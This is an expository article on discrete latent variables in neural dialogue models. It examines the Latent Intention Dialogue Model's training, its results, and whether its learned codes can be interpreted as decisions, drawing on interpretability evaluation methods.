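# Discrete latent variables in neural sequence models as interpretable decision variables

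## Latent variables in sequence models

A discrete latent variable is a variable in a statistical model that takes one of a finite set of values and has to be inferred because it does not appear in the data. Some neural text models first choose a value for such a variable and then generate a sentence based on that value. For example, a dialogue system might choose one of fifty values before generating a reply. Researchers took up these models partly because they hoped for more varied output, and partly because a person can inspect and change a choice that is represented by a single variable.

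The starting point is the ordinary sequence model, which gives a probability to a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a context c and the tokens so far, the network puts out a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole output x is the product of these:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, c)

The model generates text by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. Writing a string's probability as a product of next-token probabilities requires no assumption about which tokens depend on which, so a large enough network can in principle represent any distribution over strings. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) therefore warn in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that adding a latent variable to a model that already works so well needs a very good reason.

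*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) uses film reviews to motivate latent variables. A standard GPT-style Transformer makes no decisions except its choices of tokens. If it is trained on favourable and unfavourable reviews, it can write both, but it never decides to write an unfavourable one. Instead, it has to keep inferring from the words so far which kind of review it is writing. A single binary latent variable, sampled at the start, would determine the kind of review, so the model would not have to keep inferring it.

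A toy example, also from Fleuret, illustrates the same point. A coin toss is followed by a string of bits, each of which copies the result except for occasional errors. Suppose the error rate is 0.1. If the coin came up 1 and the model has access to that result, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9 at every step. Without access to the result, the model has to infer it from the bits so far. After the bits 1, 1, 0, the odds are nine to one that the coin came up 1, so the next bit is 1 with probability 0.82, and this calculation has to be updated after every new bit. Both methods describe the same distribution over strings, but the latent variable makes the calculation simpler.

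### Policy network, inference network, decoder

A latent variable model adds a variable z between the context c and the output x. A code is one value of z, or one combination of values if there are several variables. A policy network takes only the context as input and assigns each code a probability p(z | c); statisticians call this distribution the prior. The model draws a code from the prior, and a decoder then generates the output token by token with probability p(x | z, c). *Latent Intention Dialogue Models* (Wen, Miao and colleagues, 2017) used this arrangement to represent the intentions behind a dialogue system's replies.

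A third network, the inference network q(z | x, c), runs only during training. The training data contain contexts and finished outputs but no codes, so this network estimates from each finished output which code would have led to it. It is also called the recognition network, encoder or approximate posterior. Some designs give it the output without the context.

Since nobody observes the code, the probability of an output is a sum over all the codes that could have produced it:

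p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | z, c) · p(z | c)

Suppose a user has asked for a cheap restaurant, the model has three codes, and the reply in the training data is "Which part of town?" To keep the arithmetic readable, the likelihoods below are far higher than those of real sentences.

| Code | Policy probability | Likelihood of the reply under this code | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
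| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.072, which is p(x | c). By Bayes' rule, dividing each product by that total gives the posterior, the probability of each code once the reply is known. Code 1 was the most probable before the reply, but code 2 is by far the most probable afterwards, because the reply is ten times as likely under code 2 as under code 1. The inference network is meant to approximate the posterior in the last column, while the policy network does not receive the reply as input.

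Older dialogue systems used an explicit, hand-designed format where newer models use the latent variable z. *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi, 2018) describes how a dialogue manager output the system's next action in this format and a separate module turned it into a sentence. The format usually contained a dialogue act, a human-defined category for what an utterance does, such as requesting or offering, together with details such as the area of town. Such formats become unmanageable as the domain grows, because someone has to design a representation for every fine-grained action the system might take. A latent variable avoids this design work, but its values have no names.

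### The training objective

Training should raise p(x | c) for the outputs in the data. With three codes that is easy. With very many codes, or with a continuous variable, the sum or integral is out of reach, and so is the exact posterior. The usual remedy is to maximise a stand-in, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[ log p(x | z, c) ] − KL( q(z | x, c) ‖ p(z | c) )

E_q is the average over codes drawn from the inference network. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reproduce the actual output. The second rewards agreement between the inference network, which receives the output as input, and the policy network, which does not.

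The name comes from a short identity, which Kim and colleagues derive: log p(x | c) equals the ELBO plus the divergence of q from the true posterior. A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the quantity it stands in for, and it reaches that quantity exactly when the inference network's guess is the true posterior. In the restaurant example log p(x | c) is the natural logarithm of 0.072, or −2.63. Three possible guesses by the inference network give:

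| Guess over codes 1, 2, 3 | First term | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −3.36 | 0 | −3.36 |
| Everything on code 2 | −1.61 | 1.20 | −2.81 |
| The posterior: 0.14, 0.83, 0.03 | −2.01 | 0.62 | −2.63 |

Putting all the probability on code 2 reproduces the reply best, but it is also furthest from the policy, which gave code 2 a probability of only 0.3. Training updates all three networks at once, so the policy will also give code 2 more probability in similar contexts.

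The balance between the terms matters a lot in practice. Without the second term, the inference network could encode the entire output in z. The decoder would then score perfectly in training but be useless afterwards, when there is no finished output to encode. If the second term dominates and the decoder can predict the text well enough on its own, the optimal solution is for z to carry no information, a failure known as posterior collapse. Wen and colleagues multiplied the second term by 0.1.

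Fleuret uses artificial data to show how the information encoded in z changes with the amount it is allowed to carry. Each sequence was a row of underscores with one letter repeated eight times at a random position and exclamation marks scattered throughout as noise. The training objective penalised the information in z only above a set allowance. With the smallest allowance, the model behaved like an ordinary Transformer. With a larger one, z encoded the position of the letters, and with a still larger one, it encoded both the position and the noise. With the largest allowance, z encoded the full sequence, and the model's own output was incorrect.

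### Gaussian and categorical variables

The equations so far hold for any kind of z. The most common continuous choice is a Gaussian variable, a vector of real numbers for which the inference network outputs a mean and a spread in each dimension. Its values can be near or far from one another, and one can move gradually between them. A categorical variable takes one of K values, which have no order, so code 7 is no closer to code 8 than to code 30. Kim and colleagues explain that a categorical variable clusters sentences by the code that produced them, while a Gaussian variable gives each sentence a position in a low-dimensional space. Computing the posterior for a categorical variable takes K runs of the decoder, which is manageable for moderate K. For a Gaussian variable with a neural decoder, the posterior generally can't be computed exactly.

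A single K-way variable can distinguish only K kinds of output. Zhao and colleagues instead use M such variables and treat each combination of values as a code, which gives K^M codes. Three five-way variables give 125 codes, but the inference network needs to output only fifteen probabilities if it treats the variables as independent. Fleuret attaches sixteen binary variables to every token, which gives 65,536 codes per token, and the model samples uniformly from these codes during generation, without a learned policy.

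### Getting a gradient past a discrete choice

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the objective would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. Training moves each parameter in the direction that improves the objective. This works with a Gaussian variable z, even though z is random, because the model draws noise ε from a fixed distribution and sets z = μ + σε, where μ and σ come from the inference network. A small change in μ shifts z by the same amount, so the decoder's error can flow back through z. A discrete variable cannot change by small amounts. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a rule that outputs 1 if a score is positive and 0 if it is negative. A slight increase in the score almost always leaves the output unchanged, but at zero the output jumps. The derivative is therefore zero nearly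 everywhere, and the network that produced the score learns nothing from it.

When K is small, one can run the decoder once for every code and compute the average exactly. Niculae and colleagues report that this tends to give good results compared with any approximation, and they advise implementing it for testing even where it is too slow for real use. The methods below are for cases where the exact average requires too much computation.

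**Gumbel-Softmax** replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. It builds on an older way to draw from a categorical distribution, which adds random Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each code's probability and takes the code with the highest total. The draw is exact, but taking the highest total still has no useful gradient. Gumbel-Softmax therefore divides the totals by a temperature τ and passes them through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Totals of 1, 0.5 and 0 become weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at τ = 1, and 0.993, 0.007 and almost nothing at τ = 0.1. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) gives the limits: as τ approaches zero the samples become single codes, and as it grows they become an even mixture of all the codes. At low temperatures the gradients become erratic, and at high ones the decoder trains on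 blends of codes that never occur in use. A common variant gives the decoder the hard choice and uses the soft weights only for the gradient. In both versions the decoder must be able to accept a blend, which rules out, for instance, a z that selects between two different network architectures.

In **vector quantization**, the encoder outputs a continuous vector, the model finds the nearest of K vectors in a learned codebook, and the decoder receives that codebook vector. Its index is the discrete code. The backward pass skips the lookup and gives the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder (the "straight-through" gradient). This gradient is inexact, but the error is smaller the closer the encoder's output is to its codebook vector, so the objective includes a penalty on that distance. *Theory and Experiments on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (Roy, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) updates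 each codebook vector as a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, and notes that this procedure is close to k-means, the standard clustering algorithm. A separate network then learns to predict the codes and serves as a policy network. The lookup yields a single code rather than a distribution over codes, so the ELBO can't be used as an objective. Even so, in the paper's English–German translation experiments, the method scored 26.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 23.2 for Gumbel-Softmax.

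**The score-function estimator**, usually called REINFORCE, needs no gradient through z at all. It draws a code, looks at how well things went, and makes that code more or less probable accordingly:

gradient = E_q[ (r − b) · ∇ log q(z | x, c) ]

Here r is the learning signal, which is the decoder's log-likelihood for the output minus a penalty for departing from the policy, and b is a baseline. Without the baseline, the estimate is still correct on average but extremely noisy. In the restaurant example, if the inference network starts out equal to the policy, the signals for the three codes are −3.9, −1.6 and −4.6. All are negative, so whichever code the model draws becomes less probable, even code 2, the best one. The updates favor code 2 only when averaged over many draws. Subtracting a baseline of −3.36, the expected signal, raises code 2's signal to about +1.75 and leaves the others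 negative, without changing the average gradient. Wen and colleagues used two baselines, a learned constant and one that a small network computes from the state of the dialogue. Niculae and colleagues recommend always using a baseline with this estimator.

This family has nonetheless lagged behind the other two on large problems because of noise. Drolet, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025) narrowed the gap with a different update in *Discrete Variational Autoencoding via Policy Search*. They weight a handful of sampled codes by how well each performed, refit the encoder to the weighted sample, and limit how much the encoder can change in each step. This method outperformed both Gumbel-Softmax and quantization on image reconstruction, including on the large ImageNet dataset, but they did not test it on text.

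REINFORCE comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action according to a policy, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy to accumulate more reward. The training procedure above borrows mostly the form of this method. The inference network serves as the policy and the code as the action, but the "reward" only measures fit to sentences that people have already written. A model with a discrete z can also be trained by reinforcement learning in the full sense. Once the networks have learned from data, the policy network can draw a code in a given context, the system can receive a reward for the reply that follows, such as a score for completing the user's task, and the same formula then adjusts p(z | c). A latent variable adjusted this way is called a latent action. Wen and colleagues changed only the policy network's parameters at this stage, not the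 decoder's, so the reward affected which code the system chose but had no direct effect on how it worded the reply.

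## The Latent Intention Dialogue Model and the claim made for it

Wen and colleagues presented the Latent Intention Dialogue Model (LIDM), a restaurant-search system, in 2017. They argue for it by contrasting discrete with continuous latent variables. Earlier chat systems had used Gaussian variables, which Wen and colleagues credit with more varied replies and with regularisation (the added noise keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely). But they say that "a continuous latent space is hard to interpret", whereas discrete variables can "produce interpretable latent distributions". They add that discrete variables provide "a principled framework for semi-supervised learning", which is learning from partly labelled data. Their remark about continuous variables takes up half a sentence, and they support it with no citation or experiment.

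The same paper lists as a contribution that the training method can discover interpretable intentions in data, and that these form the basis of the agent's decisions. Wen (2018) argues more fully in a doctoral thesis, *Recurrent Neural Network Language Generation for Dialogue Systems*, that each value of the latent variable can be read as a dialogue act, and the distribution over values as a dialogue policy. On this account, a person can learn what a value means from the replies it generates, and can then override the system's choice or trace a bad reply to its source. This assumes, among other things, that each value stands for one kind of reply and that people can tell which.

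### One turn of a conversation

LIDM reuses most of the parts of an earlier system that Wen, Vandyke and colleagues built for the same task and described in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016). The 2017 paper calls this system the neural dialogue model, or NDM. NDM has no latent variable and computes a vector for its next action directly from the context, so the same context always leads to the same vector.

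Suppose a user types "I want a cheap Chinese restaurant". LIDM first replaces words such as "Chinese" with a placeholder for a food type, which lets the network learn about all food types at once. It then builds a context vector s from three parts. The first is the sentence as encoded by an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text token by token. The second is the output of belief trackers, small networks that estimate which food, price range and area the user wants and which details, such as a phone number, they have requested. The third is the number of matching restaurants in the database, sorted into six bins from "none" to "more than five".

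The policy network, which has one hidden layer, turns s into a probability for each of 50, 70 or 100 codes, depending on the version. The paper calls these codes intentions and numbers them from 0. LIDM draws a code z and forms the vector that controls the decoder. In slightly simplified notation:

d = e(z) ⊕ [ g(z) · W s ]

Here e(z) is a learned vector for the code, W is a learned matrix, and ⊕ joins two vectors end to end. The gate g(z) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each component of W s. The decoder receives nearly all of a component whose gate value is 0.95 and almost none of one whose value is 0.05. The gate is meant to keep the decoder from relying on the context alone and make it take the sampled code into account. A second LSTM then writes the reply with placeholders, which the system fills in from a matching database entry.

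After training, each code has a fixed e(z) and g(z). If the same code yields an apology in one turn and a farewell in another, the difference must come from s.

### Why the model needed seed labels

Wen and colleagues name two difficulties with learning the codes from unlabelled dialogues. The first is that they estimate gradients using REINFORCE with one sampled code per reply, and even with baselines the estimates are so noisy that the inference network does not produce sensible codes early in training. The second is posterior collapse, which they call disconnection and attribute to the LSTM decoder's strength as a language model.

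The Cambridge group had already encountered a similar problem in a model without latent variables. In *Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2016) compared several decoder designs and found that the decoder's language model competes with the vector meant to control it.

For LIDM the remedy was to give some of the replies a code before training began. The authors removed function words such as "the" and "is" from all the replies in the corpus and clustered the replies by the content words that remained. The largest cluster became the seed set for intent 0, the next largest for intent 1, and so on. No person assigned these labels. They covered about 35% of the replies in the 50-code version and 43% in the 100-code version. The paper prints these examples:

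| Intent | Replies in seed set | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | thank, goodbye |
| 1 | 91 | welcome, goodbye |
| 3 | 42 | phone, address, and placeholders for both |
| 14 | 17 | address, and its placeholder |
| 31 | 9 | located, area, and a placeholder for the area |
| 34 | 9 | area, would, like |
| 46 | 7 | food, serving, restaurant, and a placeholder for the food |
| 85 | 4 | help, anything, else |

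The clusters shrink quickly, and since they are in order of size, the codes after 85 can have had at most four examples each.

For a labelled reply, training treats the code as known and raises its probability under both the policy network and the inference network, as well as the probability of the reply given that code. For an unlabelled reply, training maximises the ELBO, but with a weight of only 0.1. By weight, labelled replies make up roughly 84 to 88% of the total, although their effect on the parameters need not be proportional.

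Training relies so heavily on the seeds that "discover" somewhat overstates what it does. Clustering had already assigned categories to more than a third of the replies and given the codes an initial meaning based on content words. The paper reports no results for a LIDM trained without seeds, so it doesn't show how readable the codes would have been in that case. The same question applies to other models in which clustering or human labels shape the categories.

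### Task success and human ratings

The experiments used CamRest676, a corpus of 676 typed conversations about finding a restaurant in Cambridge, with roughly 2,750 turns. Wen and colleagues had collected it for the predecessor system through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, for about $400. Each worker added one turn to a dialogue, playing either a user with an assignment, such as finding a Chinese restaurant in the north, or the system. Those playing the system searched a database of 99 restaurants and typed a reply. They also filled in a form recording what the user had asked for, and these forms supplied the labels for the belief trackers.

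The test set was a fifth of the dialogues, about 135. The model generated a reply at each turn of a recorded dialogue, while the user's turns stayed as recorded. A dialogue counted as a success if the system offered a restaurant that fitted the assignment and answered every request for details. Wen and colleagues also report BLEU against the human replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They took the three baseline results from the 2016 comparison of decoder designs.

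| System | Task success (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 91.6 | 1.000 |
| NDM | 76.1 | 0.212 |
| NDM with attention | 79.0 | 0.224 |
| NDM with attention and snapshot learning | 81.8 | 0.240 |
| LIDM, 50 codes | 66.9 | 0.238 |
| LIDM, 70 codes | 61.0 | 0.246 |
| LIDM, 100 codes | 63.2 | 0.242 |
| LIDM, 50 codes, after reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 0.231 |
| LIDM, 70 codes, after reinforcement learning | 81.6 | 0.230 |
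| LIDM, 100 codes, after reinforcement learning | 84.6 | 0.240 |

With attention, the decoder reweights the belief trackers' outputs for each word. Snapshot learning adds automatically generated labels for events such as whether the rest of the reply will mention a food type.

Before reinforcement learning, every version of LIDM had a success rate at least nine points below the simplest baseline's. Its wording was about as close to the human replies as the best baseline's. The paper suggests that the success rate may be low because the training objective rewards fitting the data rather than completing tasks.

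The model then made three more passes over the training dialogues using reinforcement learning, replacing the human reply at each turn with one it generated. The reward was 1 if the replacement improved the dialogue's success, −1 if it made it worse and 0 otherwise, plus half the reply's BLEU score. When a turn had a seed label, the model had to use the labelled code, so the seed labels still influenced training at this stage.

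Success rose by between 15.5 and 21.4 points. The paper's conclusion that the models outperformed all three baselines is slightly too strong, because the 70-code version scored just below the best baseline. The 100-code version's lead of 2.8 points amounts to about four test dialogues. The 2017 comparison also leaves out a version of NDM with a hand-written scoring rule that favoured giving requested details. Wen and colleagues had reported 83.8% for that version in the earlier NDM paper, which is higher than two of the three LIDM results.

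The baselines also differ from LIDM in more than the latent variable. Wen's notes in *NNDial*, the released code, list changes since the earliest versions, including a different optimiser and an encoder that processes the user's sentence in both directions, and LIDM had both. The table therefore shows that a system with a discrete latent variable can compete with its predecessors, but not how much the variable contributed.

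The jump in success rate after reinforcement learning is better evidence than the comparison with the baselines that the codes affect the model's responses. That stage adjusted only the choice of code, so it could not have raised the success rate by twenty points if the seeded model's decoder had made no use of the codes.

The authors also asked paid judges to hold conversations with three of the systems and rate them, collecting 200 dialogues for each.

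| Measure | NDM | LIDM | LIDM after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged successful | 91.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Comprehension, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Naturalness, out of 5 | 4.08 | 4.29 | 4.28 |
| Average number of turns | 4.45 | 4.54 | 4.29 |

The large gap in task success nearly disappeared. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the corpus measure, which favours greedy behaviour. Since the recorded user cannot react, a system scores better by giving as much information as it can early, in case the user's later turns no longer fit. LIDM behaved this way after reinforcement learning, and in the printed examples it supplies an address and phone number that the user has not asked for. Some of the twenty points probably reflect this behaviour more than better service.

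The gains in naturalness, by contrast, were statistically significant for both versions of LIDM. When judges rated the system, it sampled its code from the five most probable ones, whereas in the corpus test it always took the most probable. The paper attributes the higher ratings to this sampling, which lets the system respond to the same situation in different ways. That is plausible, but the judges did not rate a LIDM without sampling.

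### Intent 0

The evidence that people can interpret the codes is a set of sample dialogues. For each turn, the paper prints the three or four most probable codes, their probabilities and the reply each would produce. In the sample from the 100-code version before reinforcement learning, intent 0 appears in all five turns and is the most probable code in four. The seed set for intent 0 consisted of 138 replies with the content words "thank" and "goodbye".

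| The user's turn | Probability of intent 0 | Reply under intent 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for Indonesian food | 0.71 | An apology that there are no Indonesian restaurants, and an offer of something else |
| Asks for Indian food instead | 0.59 | A count of nine restaurants in the east of town, and an offer of their address |
| Chooses the east side | 0.62 | The name of one restaurant, and an offer of its telephone number |
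| Asks for the address and phone number | 0.15 | Both details, and an offer of further help |
| Gives thanks and says goodbye | 0.57 | "thank you, goodbye" |

Only the last reply fits the seed set. A reader who looked up intent 0 in the table of seeds would have expected the system to end the conversation at the first turn.

Other codes match their seed words much better. Intent 34, seeded with "area", "would" and "like", produces questions in the first two turns about which location or area the user would like. Intent 3, seeded with phone numbers and addresses, gives the address and phone number. Intent 1 produces "you are welcome. goodbye." Intent 46 produces a statement that no restaurants serve Indonesian food, which at least matches its seed words. Of the five codes that appear in both the printed seed table and this dialogue, four do roughly what their seed words suggest.

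The alternatives within a turn share the same context and differ only in the code, so each turn amounts to a small intervention, in which one sets the code by hand and sees how the output changes. In the first turn, switching from intent 0 to intent 34 replaces an apology with a question about location. In the last turn, the four codes shown produce four ways of saying goodbye. Similarly, in the samples after reinforcement learning, three codes all give the address and telephone number of the restaurant Golden House in almost the same words. A single code can thus cover several dialogue acts, and several codes can produce the same act. This overlap between codes is not surprising, because clustering by content words separates "welcome, goodbye" from "thank, goodbye" although both close a conversation.

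Wen and colleagues acknowledge the problem with intent 0 and attribute it mainly to the variance that inference introduces. They don't explain the mechanism, but the training procedure suggests one. For an unlabelled apology, the inference network samples a single code, and early in training this sample is unreliable. Whenever the sample is intent 0, the decoder is trained to produce the apology under intent 0. The context vector already encodes the lack of a database match, so the decoder can learn to apologise when there are no matches and to say goodbye when the user does.

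The ELBO does not discourage any of this, because a code that covers five kinds of reply can still score well on both of the ELBO's terms.

Noise in inference may then explain how apologies came to be grouped under intent 0, but it cannot explain how the trained model separates them from farewells. Because e(0) and g(0) are the same in every turn, the decoder must be using the context that passes through the gate to distinguish the two situations. For this code, the model has partly returned to the disconnection that the seeds and the gate were meant to prevent. If so, a less noisy gradient might not be enough. One would also have to restrict what the decoder receives from the context, or add a term to the objective that ties each code to one kind of reply.

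*Deep Generative Models for Natural Language Processing* (Miao, 2017), a thesis by another of LIDM's inventors, presents the same behaviour more favourably, as the model's ability to generate different replies from one intention in different contexts. This is reasonable up to a point, since an intention to recommend a restaurant ought to produce different sentences for different restaurants. But an apology, a recommendation and a farewell have no obvious purpose in common, so it is doubtful that "intention" is the right word for a code that produces all three. Intent 0 also does not fit the reading of codes as dialogue acts in Wen's thesis.

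Miao also writes that one can interpret the intentions by the content words in the generated replies, and cites a table as support. But that table lists the seed clusters, whose words come from human replies sorted before training. It therefore shows what was assigned to each code, not what the trained model does with it. The two differ for intent 0.

The experiments measured performance with success rates, BLEU and ratings from hundreds of conversations, but the paper's evidence for interpretability is three short dialogues, which show 18 of the 100 codes. No judge was asked to predict what a code would produce or to name it, and the paper does not compare the codes with human-labelled dialogue acts. It is also unclear how typical the main sample is, because its user turns match, almost word for word, a transcript that Wen and colleagues had published for the predecessor system. The turns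 were probably reused to make the systems comparable. In later work on interpreting such codes, for example, Hudeček and Dušek (2022) proposed in *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision* a way to explain what a related dialogue model's codes mean in terms of system actions.

The 2017 paper did not test the other half of the claim, that continuous spaces are hard to interpret, because none of its systems had a continuous latent variable. The group's earlier work gives some reason to doubt this half. NDM represents its next action as a continuous vector, although not a random one. When Wen and colleagues projected these vectors onto a plane and marked each with the first three words of its reply, they found clear clusters by type of system intent, although they had not trained the model on dialogue acts. In the later study of decoder designs, they used automatic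 labels to train part of such a vector to signal particular events, for example that the system had already offered a restaurant. They reported that this part, which was still continuous, appeared to become transparent and interpretable.

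## What makes a latent variable an interpretable decision variable

Wen and colleagues called their codes intentions based on a few sample dialogues. That name implies several separate claims, and some can be true of a model while others are false. Zhao and colleagues say that an interpretable code should capture salient features of the reply and have a meaning that does not depend on the context. To call the code a decision, we also need to show that the system chooses it before producing the reply and that the choice affects the reply. If training "discovers" intentions, another training run should find roughly the same ones.

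| Premise | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the code | Mutual information; setting the code by hand | The output stays the same whatever the code |
| Each code gathers outputs that people would group together | Homogeneity; naming a code from some examples and checking the name on others | The codes match human categories no better than random groups do, and names fail on new examples |
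| A code means the same in every context | Naming a code in some contexts and checking the name in others | The name holds only in the contexts it came from |
| The system chooses the code from the context, before the output exists | Comparing the policy network's predictions with codes inferred from finished outputs | The policy network predicts no better than the codes' overall frequencies do |
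| The reading survives retraining | Comparing the codes from several training runs | The runs sort the same outputs into unrelated groups |

### Dependence on the code

Mutual information measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the output. This uncertainty is the entropy H, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

I(code; output) = H(output) − H(output | code)

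If four codes are equally common and each always produces its own fixed reply, the mutual information between code and reply is two bits. If the distribution of replies is the same for every code, the mutual information is zero.

A high value does not prove that the decoder uses the code, because the code and the output both depend on the context. A system's codes could be easy to name and sort replies perfectly into requests, offers, apologies and farewells, and its policy network could pick the fitting code every time. The decoder could still ignore the code and write the reply from the context alone. An operator who saw "apologise" before every apology would take it for the system's decision. Only an intervention, such as changing the code to "offer" and seeing that the system still apologises, would reveal the problem.

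Hudeček and Dušek came close to this case in practice when they let the decoder attend directly to the user's words. On MultiWOZ, a corpus of tourist-information dialogues, the mutual information between codes and replies fell by more than four fifths, but a decision tree could still predict the system's action from the codes with 66% accuracy, compared with 69% before. Accuracy fell further on the smaller CamRest676 corpus. Such a classifier, called a probe, can show that a model contains information about a feature, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. A probe's success therefore does not establish that the feature is a decision variable.

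To test whether replies depend on the latent code, Zhao and colleagues pass each generated reply back through the inference network and count how often it recovers the code the decoder received. This check is useful, but the policy network selects the code based on the context, so the context could account for some of the agreement. Drawing the code at random would remove that possibility.

Random codes can also put the decoder in a situation that did not occur in training, such as a farewell code combined with a user's opening question, and its reply may then reveal little about how the code works in ordinary use. Researchers have had a related dispute about interventions on continuous activity inside networks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the charge that such interventions create illusions of understanding.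 They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the critics' definition, and they attribute the critics' practical examples to how the critics trained and evaluated their interventions. With a discrete code, a simple precaution is to try only codes that the policy network gives a reasonable probability in that context.

### Groups that people recognise

A code can completely control the output without being interpretable. A hash function maps each text to a fixed, arbitrary-looking number. Suppose each reply in a corpus has its own hash as its code, and the decoder has memorised which reply belongs to which number. The mutual information between code and reply is then as high as possible, and changing the code changes the reply in every context. But each code stands for only one reply, so a person who has memorised a thousand codes still can't guess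 what the next one will produce.

Homogeneity is the usual measure of whether codes line up with human categories. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, define it as:

homogeneity = 1 − H(class | code) / H(class)

H(class) is the uncertainty about an utterance's human label before one knows its code, and H(class | code) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Take four requests and four offers. Code 1 contains three of the requests and one offer, and code 2 contains one request and three offers. Without the code, the two labels are equally likely, so H(class) is 1 bit. Within either code the odds are three to one, which leaves 0.81 bits:

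H(class | code) = −(0.75 · log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.25) = 0.81

Homogeneity is therefore only 0.19, although someone who guessed the majority label for each code would be right three times out of four.

If every utterance has its own code, the code determines the class and homogeneity is 1. The meaningless hash codes would also score 1. Rosenberg and Hirschberg therefore balance homogeneity with completeness, which measures how far each class stays within one code. Its formula is the same with class and code swapped. Eight equally common codes have an entropy of 3 bits, and knowing the class still leaves four possible codes, or 2 bits, so completeness is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Their V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, here 0.5.

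Zhao and colleagues nevertheless use homogeneity alone. Their training objective spreads utterances evenly over the codes, so a common dialogue act must occupy several codes, and completeness would penalise the model for this. That choice is reasonable, but a homogeneity score then needs to be compared with chance. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight utterances above into two codes of four, 34 score 0.19 or more. Hudeček and Dušek made this comparison and found that random groups scored 0.20 against the action labels of CamRest676 and 0.02 against those of MultiWOZ. The CamRest676 score is probably higher because the corpus is small, so many codes contain only a few replies.

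Homogeneity also depends on whose categories one uses. A code that grouped all utterances about the weather would score badly against dialogue-act labels, even though people could easily name it. People can supply the categories instead. Zhao and colleagues showed two experts five random utterances from each code and asked for a name that fitted as many as possible. Crowd workers then saw the name with five other utterances from the same code and selected those that matched. The researchers mixed in negative examples to catch workers who selected at random.

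Research on topic models has taken this procedure further. A topic model sorts documents by theme and represents each theme by a list of its most probable words. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) gave annotators seven documents and fifteen keywords from one topic and asked them for a label. The annotators then rated how well seven more documents fitted that label, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model gave these documents topic probabilities ranging from high to low, and a control document had a probability near zero. Annotators generally agreed with one another more than with the model. For several topics from BERTopic, a modern clustering method, their ratings were negatively correlated with the model's scores.

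The annotators could do the task when the groups were good. On groups built from Wikipedia's category labels, their agreement about fit was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the models' topics, it averaged between 0.31 and 0.71. The study also found that the best language models could replace a single annotator in this task, but replacing one annotator doesn't reveal disagreement among several people, which is one of the clearest signs of a poor category.

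### Names that mislead

People often name a topic or a code after looking at a short list, and experiments since 2009 have shown several ways this goes wrong. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word-intrusion test, in which a judge sees a topic's five most probable words and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and tries to find the intruder. This is easy with "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". Another topic had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own top words. A reader who saw the list under the heading "politics" might well have overlooked that word.

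They also tested whether people agreed with the topics that a model assigned to a document. The model that was generally best at predicting unseen text did worst on both tests. Likewise, a better ELBO is not evidence that LIDM's codes are easier to read.

The intrusion test can also reject good categories. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel et al., 2021) reports a *New York Times* topic with words such as "bedroom", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker". Only 23% of judges found the intruder, yet the words are typical of property listings, which a reader of the articles would have recognised. Automated coherence scores, which reward words that often occur together, did not solve the problem. They ranked one neural model clearly first, but people preferred that model on the intrusion test and a much older one when they rated the topics directly.

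*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) raises a more serious doubt about naming from examples, which is that a name can describe a neuron's examples accurately and still be wrong about the neuron. A neuron in the language model BERT can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it in fact encodes something far more complex, and so can a weighted sum of several neurons' activations. What a neuron appears to encode also depends on the text collection that supplies its most strongly activating examples. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one corpus.

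Discrete codes avoid part of this problem because each code has a definite set of members, so one can sample examples at random from the whole set. A neuron is more or less active on every sentence, and annotators usually see only the extreme cases. The interpretation of a code still depends on the corpus, however. A code that groups price questions in restaurant dialogues may group something else in conversations about trains.

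Later work has mostly examined the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a language model's internal activity with many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) finds that for the less interpretable features, accuracy drops sharply between the strongest and the weakest activating examples, so a feature judged only by its strongest examples can seem more interpretable than it is.

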